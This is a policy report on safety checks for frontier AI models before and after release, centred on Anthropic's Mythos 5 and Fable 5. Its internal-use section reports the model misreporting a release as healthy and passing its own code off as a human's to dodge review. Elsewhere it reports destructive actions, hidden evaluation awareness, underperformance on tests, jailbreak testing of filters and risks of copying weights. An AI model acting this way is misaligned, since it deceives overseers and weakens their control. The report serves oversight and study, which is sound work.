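# Safety checks on frontier AI models before and after release

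## The stages at which a frontier model can be checked

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's network or develop a dangerous virus, so developers, governments and independent testers check the models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They can do this during training, while only the developer's staff use the model, shortly before its public release, or after release.

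A pre-release check is testing and review of a model before the public or any paying customer can use it, and the result can change or stop the release. Post-release monitoring means watching how people use a released model and how it behaves, to find and correct dangers. Developers run most of the tests themselves, but they also bring in external evaluators, which are either private organisations or government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

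### One model from training to release

On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both have the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it can do. They differ in their safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals, filters, account checks and protection of the weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic has lifted for Mythos 5. Many of the details below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

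Training takes weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a developer first trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model's behaviour by alternating between further training and tests. Normally only the company's own engineers can access the model at this stage, and the most obvious danger is that someone steals it. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think such states were prioritising this.

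Some checks can happen before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that developers submit a risk assessment to the government before a very large training run. Belfield acknowledged, however, that developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. Developers can check more once training is under way. Anthropic tests "snapshots", copies of the model saved at various points, and bases its final judgement partly on the trend between them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also covers the training data and the simulated environments in which the model practised.

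A developer can halt training at any time, but this does not remove the risk of theft. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 paper by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, treats training as much harder to reverse than release through a company's own servers. Its reason is that customers lose access when the company takes a model offline, while trained weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

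The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff and systems work with the model before release, or without any release. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in this way. Employees could misuse a model at this stage, and a model with access to company systems could damage research or copy its own weights elsewhere. The system card records milder failures. In one case the model reported a software release as healthy without checking it sufficiently, and in another it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A developer can test a model before allowing internal use, as Anthropic did when it assessed the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, and can monitor the model's work afterwards. It can also switch the model off, but that does not repair sabotaged research or retrieve copied weights. People outside the company see very little of this stage. *The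 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes among its research priorities secure infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of internal use above regulatory thresholds.

A limited release gives access only to chosen outside partners. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It also planned a separate programme for selected biology researchers, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). At this stage the developer knows who its users are and can cut any of them off. It must also check the partners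 as well as the model, because a careless or compromised partner has access to a version with fewer protections. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments legally require security measures from anyone with such privileged access.

General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, and from here on "release" alone means general release. Fable 5 reached this stage on the day of its launch. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests, and when they detect a topic such as cyberattacks or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

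The public is a much larger group of testers than any company can hire, and it includes people who intend harm. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched both versions off for every customer. Access returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A developer can withdraw and restore a model that runs on its own servers within weeks, but it cannot take back what users have already obtained from the model, such as a working attack program or a dangerous laboratory protocol.

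Anthropic deliberately kept Fable 5's weights to itself. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can then recall. The Chinese company Z.ai took this route in stages with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai first gave selected security partners access and held the weights back for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

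Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, says developers can still follow modified copies on public hosting sites and infer patterns of misuse from abuse of similar models that companies still control. It concedes that this does not close the gap. Publication also helps with checking, because researchers anywhere can inspect the model directly without the developer's permission, but the copies stay in circulation whatever they find. Dangerous capabilities may also become downloadable soon after they appear in closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months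 to a year.

### What a check can establish

A check may concern what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. According to the law firm BCLP, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates risks from a model's capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, from risks from its propensities, such as lawlessness or a mismatch with human intent. Safeguards need a separate test because they can fail even when the developer understands the model well.

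A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping with biology. A success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Testers therefore use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. For much of its biological and chemical testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal gives no information about ability. Results also depend on the tester's skill. In the chemistry tests, the model could contribute more when its human users supplied more expertise and elicitation.

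In one biology exercise, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with doctorates with someone skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI tools. Six pairs is a small sample, and designing a defence on paper is very different from producing a weapon. Still, Anthropic called the exercise the strongest single signal that the model might substitute for scarce expertise.

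Results like these help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

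Checking behaviour requires different evidence. A model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so, or it may delete files it should have left alone, even when nobody asked it to cause harm. To learn what a model does by default and how often, testers need many varied, realistic situations and records of actual work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. The main obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic measured significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always mention this recognition in its written reasoning.

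Capability results depend partly on behaviour, because a model that holds back in a test looks weaker than it is. Even the helpful-only version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

Testers check whether safeguards hold by attacking the whole product, including its filters. They look for a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Results like these indicate how much effort a jailbreak is likely to take, but they cannot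 prove that none exists. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one set of weights, so what Anthropic learned about the underlying capabilities of Mythos 5 also applies to Fable 5, and the company expects the two to behave similarly. The results of testing Fable 5's filters do not apply to Mythos 5, where the corresponding filters are off. They also would not apply to a leaked copy of the weights, which could be run without the filters. For open-weight models, the most important test is therefore whether safeguards survive further training by a hostile user. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of such training can often remove current safeguards.

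### The dangers that testing rules name

In practice, the rules focus on a few dangers that are severe and hard to reverse, although developers could test for almost anything. Anthropic's proposals to governments list four such dangers.

The first risk is cyberattack. Frontier models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, and defenders use the same skill to fix them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Another risk is biological weapons, because a model could supply knowledge or expert judgement that an attacker lacks, although the attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

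The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Anthropic has since become less confident about the behaviour of its own models. In June, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "very low" for Mythos 5, but it rated the risk as "low" for the later Claude Fable 5.1, citing incidents that had come to light in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already explained the change in its August risk report, a periodic account of the risk from all of a developer's models that is not tied to one release.

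The remaining danger, automated AI research, is indirect. A model that does the work of AI researchers could bring on the other three dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff.

Lists of risks vary somewhat. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) shows that the European code gives special attention to loss of control, cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which it groups together. Some frameworks, including one of the two that Anthropic applies to its own models, add harmful manipulation of people.

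These dangers can arise at different stages. An outsider who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually needs access to the model, so the company can keep it from them by not releasing it, unless they steal it. Loss of control and automated research can begin inside the company, before any customer has used the model.

### Where the effort should go

Time, skilled testers and computing power are limited, and delaying a useful model has drawbacks, so checking effort has to be divided among the stages before and after release. The best division may change as models improve, because more capable models can do more damage if a test misses something, are better at recognising tests, and are more useful to their developers before release.

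One view is that most checking should happen before release, when a bad result can still keep a dangerous model from the public. Another is that most should happen after release, because test performance poorly predicts what happens in real use. METR argues for checking earlier than either, because a model can cause serious harm if it is stolen or used internally before release.

Hardly anyone would drop the other checks entirely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing for the four dangers. The company's proposals to governments also cover internal use, a risk report every six months and the reporting of serious incidents. METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary but not sufficient on its own.

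## Why a check before release can be worth more than a response afterwards

A check before release delays users' access to every model, including the safe ones. A response after release has little downside unless something goes wrong, but by then some of the harm has already happened. The calculation below compares the two using numbers invented for this report, so the differences between the cases matter more than the figures themselves.

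### When a test pays for itself

Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability p. A test catches the danger with probability s and delays release by D days. Users and the developer together lose b for each day they go without the model. If the test catches the danger, the developer fixes it or holds the model back, and no harm follows. If a dangerous model is released, it does harm h each day for the T days it takes someone to detect and correct the problem. It also does irreversible harm K, such as deaths in an epidemic. All harms and losses are in the same unit.

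A dangerous model that slips through therefore does harm of h × T + K. The test prevents this only if the model is dangerous and the test catches it. Ignoring false alarms, the test pays when

p × s × (h × T + K) > b × D

If p = 0.05, s = 0.6, h = 2, T = 10, b = 0.1 and D = 30, the loss from the delay is 0.1 × 30 = 3. If people can correct all the harm, K is 0 and the test prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6. It would then be better to release the model and fix problems as they appear. With K = 200, the test prevents an expected harm of 6.6, more than twice the loss from the delay. The table adds some variations.

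| Case | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Does the test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm correctable (K = 0) | 0.6 | 3 | No |
| All harm correctable, but correction takes 60 days | 3.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Permanent harm (K = 200) | 6.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Permanent harm, correction takes one day | 6.06 | 3 | Yes |
| Permanent harm, weaker test (s = 0.2) | 2.2 | 3 | No |
| More capable model (h = 4, K = 400, b = 0.2) | 13.2 | 6 | Yes |
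| More capable model, weaker test (s = 0.3) | 6.6 | 6 | Barely |

When most of the harm is permanent, a faster response hardly reduces the value of the test. Cutting the correction time from ten days to one lowers the harm that the test prevents from 6.6 to 6.06. These figures somewhat understate the effect of a fast response, because in practice a developer that cuts off an attacker early may prevent some of the permanent harm.

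The quality of the test matters just as much. With K = 200, the test has to catch at least 27% of dangers to justify the users' wait. At 20% it prevents only 2.2, which is not enough. A poor test could also do damage that the formula leaves out, if people watch the released model less carefully because it passed.

False alarms add a further cost. Let f be the chance that a safe model fails the test and F the cost each time this happens. The test then pays when

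p × s × (h × T + K) > b × D + (1 − p) × f × F

If one safe model in ten fails, and each failure leads to another 60 days of checking, F is 6 and false alarms add about 0.6 to the cost. With K = 200, the test is still clearly worthwhile. If the developer instead permanently shelves every model that fails, and a safe model is worth 100, the same rate of false alarms adds 9.5, and the test's cost exceeds its benefit. A test can therefore produce many more false alarms and still be worthwhile if failing it leads to further checks rather than a permanent ban.

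A more capable model can do more harm each day and more permanent harm, which strengthens the case for testing before release, but it is also more useful, so each day of delay loses more benefit. If harm and usefulness both double, the harm prevented by the test is still 2.2 times the benefit lost to delay, and the net gain doubles from 3.6 to 7.2. If the test also becomes half as good at catching danger, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested, almost all of that gain disappears. Greater capability therefore favours earlier checks only if the potential harm grows faster than the value of early access and the tests remain as good at catching danger.

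### Rules beforehand or payment afterwards

A government could leave the decision to the developer and make it pay for any harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares this approach with safety regulation. Under liability, people decide how careful to be, knowing that a court may make them pay, whereas regulation requires them to meet a standard of care before they may carry on the activity.

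A regulator usually knows less about a particular risk than the person who creates it, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability leaves the decision about how much care to take to the person who knows more about the risk, but that person will take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or could not afford the damages. In Shavell's model, someone with assets y and a chance q of facing a lawsuit behaves as if the harm were q times the smaller of y and the actual harm.

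The same thing could happen with a frontier model. In the case above with K = 200, a dangerous model does total harm of 220. Suppose its developer has assets of 50 and faces a lawsuit half the time, so it expects to pay 25. Testing would save the developer 0.05 × 0.6 × 25 = 0.75. If the developer bears the full delay cost of 3, it will skip a test that would have saved society 6.6.

Shavell also worked through an example in which accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability alone did better than regulation alone when people had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the first case, the best policy combined liability with a requirement to spend at least $70 on care, less than the $86.12 a regulator would require without liability. The requirement affected only the people who could do the least harm, because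 liability already led the rest to spend more.

Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. A check before release has a similar drawback, because the delay counted in the calculation affects safe models too. Even so, Shavell (1983) concluded in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that direct rules should constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

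Much of this reasoning applies to frontier models. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help could cost far more than any company owns, and investigators might never trace it to the model. But the developer knows its model better than any agency does. Shavell extends the theory to a regulator with its own knowledge, and a government may well know more than a company about weapons programmes and likely attackers. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how potential harms are distributed across the activities it regulates, which nobody knows for frontier models.

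Liability also differs from monitoring a model and correcting it after release, because it works largely by making people careful in advance. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused might test its model even if no rule required it. Shavell's work therefore helps to decide whether a government should require checks, but it doesn't settle how a careful developer should divide its effort between testing and monitoring.

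### Choices that nobody can undo

Permanent harm made the largest difference in the calculation. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how it affects decisions, starting with Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. Both papers concern decisions such as whether to build on wild land before anyone knows what the land is worth in its natural state.

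The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can convert a forest to farmland now or wait and learn how valuable the forest is. If the government waits and the forest turns out to be very valuable, preserving it brings benefits of 320 and farming it brings 140. If the forest turns out to be less valuable, preserving it brings only 60 and farming it still brings 140. Waiting lets the government pick the better option in either case, which it can't do once it has cleared the forest. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the expected gain from keeping the choice open and learning more.

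Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, analysed a simple case that closely matches the calculation above. Developing the land now brings a guaranteed benefit in the first period but may cause a loss in the second. If the decision-maker will learn in between whether the loss would occur, waiting is better when the probability of the loss times its size exceeds the first period's benefit. For a frontier model, that benefit corresponds to the value of releasing it D days earlier, b × D, and the loss corresponds to h × T + K. The rule is then the same as for a test that never misses a danger.

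An irreversible action can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against its costs in the usual way. If early development is valuable enough, it is right to go ahead at once, even though more information will arrive later.

The result depends on several conditions. First, waiting must produce information. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Similarly, holding a model back for 30 days without a useful test would teach the developer nothing. The original papers also rely on simple benefit functions or an all-or-nothing choice, whereas developers have options between full release and none, such as giving access to a few partners first. Later economists found apparent exceptions when they relaxed these assumptions.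 Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the result still holds widely, and that the two genuine exceptions they discuss probably matter little in practice.

A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes learn about a risk only by taking it. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site holds enough oil. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann believed most environmental decisions were more like the forest case.

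Developers of frontier models can learn both from testing before release and from use afterwards. Specialists can test whether a model helps with virus design while it is still inside the company, but some ways around its filters may appear only when very large numbers of people try to find them. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied decisions that involve both kinds of learning. They assumed that information might arrive on its own and that developing more land would make this more likely. In their model, the best choice is often to develop only part of the land. Limited release follows the same logic, provided the chosen partners would encounter the dangers that matter.

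Waiting can also cause permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that postpones action to learn more may allow irreversible warming. Holding back a frontier model that finds software flaws presents a similar problem, because defenders cannot use it to repair flaws that attackers may already be exploiting. The calculation can include this harm in b, although b would then be much higher for some models than for others.

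The argument about irreversibility applies most fully to open-weight models. Developers can withdraw other models after release, though some of the harm may be permanent.

### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is young, people can easily change how it develops, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

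Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives several historical examples of how hard it is to change a technology once it is widely used. At the start of the 20th century, some cars ran on electricity and others on petrol, but petrol cars came to dominate. People have known for many decades that petrol cars pollute more, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. In nuclear power, heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer, but the choice of light-water reactors for submarines gave that design a lead that its rivals never closed. Governments were more successful with leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, forcing a move to substitutes that initially cost more. Late control is therefore sometimes possible, especially when a workable substitute exists.

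The dilemma is less severe for a single model than for a whole technology. A company can quickly switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but removing AI from all the schools, hospitals and businesses that rely on it would be much harder. Checking each new model also lets governments and developers revise their decisions often, because testers can change what they look for with every release. A car design, by contrast, may stay on the road for decades.

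An early law could require tests for the wrong dangers. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma when explaining Anthropic's position in 2023 and 2024. The company already thought that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or might itself escape human control. But it did not know exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, and Amodei saw a high risk that a detailed law would create pointless work and miss the most serious dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that later laws could draw on better evidence. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding tests.

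In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, and may lose the chance to govern AI if they act too late. They note that decades used to pass between a breakthrough and its widespread use, while AI capabilities now advance in months. They therefore propose a middle course, which is to build the capacity to govern AI now. Skilled government testers, for instance, could make later tests more likely to catch a danger without delaying any model today.

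*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls tests before deployment necessary but not sufficient. It proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts. This would address theft and other dangers inside the company, which the calculation leaves out because it assumes that harm begins only at release. But the proposal faces the Collingridge dilemma in its strongest form, because the government would have to judge a system that does not yet exist.

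### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

The calculation left open whether a more capable technology calls for more caution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) addresses this question for a technology that spreads through the whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may later cause a disaster. If a disaster occurs, the damage in each sector that uses the new technology is proportional to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

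A planner who wants the best outcome for society adopts the technology in a given sector once the extra output today exceeds

μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the loss it would then suffer over time. The expected loss is a probability multiplied by a harm, like the saving from a test.

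Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman's example begins with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Under their rule for updating beliefs, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The planner therefore starts with the sectors that could do the least damage, expands slowly and speeds up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors could not switch back and that annual damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

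A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The potential damage grows along with the technology, and when future benefits are growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small part of their total value. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. In the example above with invented numbers, the effect of capability also depended on how the possible harm compared with the benefits.

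Without regulation, companies usually adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of any damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

These results apply only partly to release decisions. Adoption over 40 or 60 years is very different from a 30-day test, and a company can release a model long before most hospitals or banks use it. The planner also learns simply because time passes, whether or not anyone uses or tests the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and that faster adoption could become the best policy if regulation or something else prevented misuse. The second point matters for frontier models because a developer with safeguards that demonstrably work has much less reason to delay release.

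### The case for learning from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions whether society can learn about AI's harms by waiting. If regulators learn about them only when people use AI in the real world, slower adoption delays the discovery as well as the benefits. Faster adoption is then generally better, particularly if society could later reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

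Gans's earlier paper on the direction of innovation shows how such learning could work. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If no harm appears, that chance falls to about 11% when half the economy uses the technology, and to zero when the whole economy does. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 20% however long people wait. The paper also finds that, in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm is better than restricting a technology in advance, because a ban gives up the benefits even when the technology turns out to be safe.

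This argument is strong for harms that appear gradually and that people can correct, but much weaker for catastrophes. In the earlier paper, companies can change technology freely in each period, and the harm is at most twice the gain from a single step of innovation. These assumptions leave out most of what K represents, and the calculation above also favoured release when K was 0. The result about liability also holds only if companies can pay for the harm they cause, and Shavell showed that they often cannot. Testers can also learn a good deal about some dangers without releasing the model. For example, Anthropic's exercise with pairs of biologists gave it evidence about Mythos 5's biological abilities before any customer had access.

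### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations, workers and laws take time to change. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, over trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from people. They also doubt that a developer can do much about misuse by changing the model, because the model often lacks the context needed to identify misuse. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and an email provider's filters may be better placed to stop the fraud.

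Unlike testing, resilience protects against every model, including stolen ones, foreign ones and those that passed a test they should have failed. Suppose that better defences reduce K from 200 to 50. This saves an expected 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 for each model, compared with 6.6 from the test. Once the defences are in place, the test prevents only 2.1, which is less than its cost of 3. These figures leave out the cost of the defences, but that could be spread over many models, while each new model needs its own test.

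Early rules also look worse from this point of view, because they may require tests for the wrong danger. Such tests make society poorer by delaying a release as much as useful ones would, yet they catch almost nothing. Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 largely supports this concern.

One reply is that people now know more about what to test for. Amodei thinks the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found prove the cybersecurity risk. Amodei also believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may not be far behind, but these are forecasts, and the evidence for them is less complete. The objection about wrong targets is therefore much weaker for cyberattacks, but it has weakened less for loss of control.

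Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the danger is misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its lawyers before it benefits fully from a new model, while a criminal group can start using the model the day it is released. Some defenders adopt AI quickly too, but everyone who runs vulnerable software then has to install the fixes, and an attacker needs to find only one system without them.

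Society is most likely to adapt when harm is gradual, visible and repairable. A school that finds students copying their essays from a chatbot can set different assignments the following term. Even gradual harm may be hard to reverse, though. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models after it became clear that they were harming students' learning. Society has much less time to adapt when the first serious incident could be a catastrophe. A new vaccine takes months to produce and distribute, and an epidemic can spread widely in that time.

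A delay can also improve resilience. If defenders use the 30 days before release to repair their systems, they may reduce the permanent harm from 200 to 120 even if the test finds nothing. This would reduce expected harm by 0.05 × 80 = 4, which is more than the loss of 3 from the delay. Defenders need to know what to repair, so they may need early access to the model, as members of Project Glasswing had with Mythos 5. The extra time helps them only while attackers lack a comparable model. If another developer is about to publish one, the delay gives defenders only a few useful days, but the loss is still 3.

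## How companies test a model and when their rules require it

The calculation above reduced a test to one number, its chance of catching a danger. In practice, a pre-release check is a series of steps, each using the results of the one before. An early mistake, such as testing for the wrong threat, can therefore affect the final decision without anyone noticing.

### From a threat to a decision

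A developer starts by choosing a specific threat, because testers cannot look for danger in general. This means describing who might cause harm, what stops them now and how the model could help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers two groups who might want a chemical or biological weapon. The first is people who have only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and want a weapon of a known kind. They lack ordinary expertise. The second is teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, who want a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These teams have ordinary expertise but would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

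The developer then turns each threat into a capability threshold. Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialist, so that the team could design, test, produce and spread the new agent with the model's help. Anthropic compares this with a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, testers might compare each model only with its predecessor and miss a large increase built up from many small ones.

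Even thresholds that look more exact can depend on estimates. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the rate at which AI capabilities improve to double, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. That would mean two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at the threshold would multiply it by about 81. But someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which test results would show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

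After a company sets a threshold, testers choose tasks that a model should manage only if it is close to that level, then try to get the model's best performance on them. This step, called elicitation, is easy to do badly. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated the model. Still, anyone who later uses a low score needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

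Evaluations range from automated question sets, which a developer can run on every snapshot, to exercises with human experts that take weeks to organise. As models improve, the tasks become too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June release. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

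Harder tests can be expensive. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that clients had asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

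The capability results determine how strong the safeguards must be, and another group of testers then tries to break those safeguards. Anthropic has long paid outsiders for jailbreaks, but it doubted that they could imitate the most sophisticated attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system it built to search for jailbreaks. The goal was to match or beat the combined findings of all its paid outsiders on the filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with bounty programmes it ran on its biology filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. A system like this can attack the filters again after every change, whereas a bounty programme takes weeks to attract people and collect their findings.

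External evaluators may work on any of these steps, usually in parallel with the developer. They send their findings to the developer, which often publishes a summary in the system card. They can publish criticism or refuse to assess the model, but they have no power to stop the release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves release decisions based on the risk assessment. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing the model's risks with those that other developers' models already pose.

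Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. If a model reached the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing biological and chemical protections to more kinds of request and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. Its recommendation for the whole industry goes further and would probably require much stronger protection of the model's weights, roughly at the second-highest of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

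### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to apply the CB-2 threshold again in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced another pair of products built on one model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that apply for access. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

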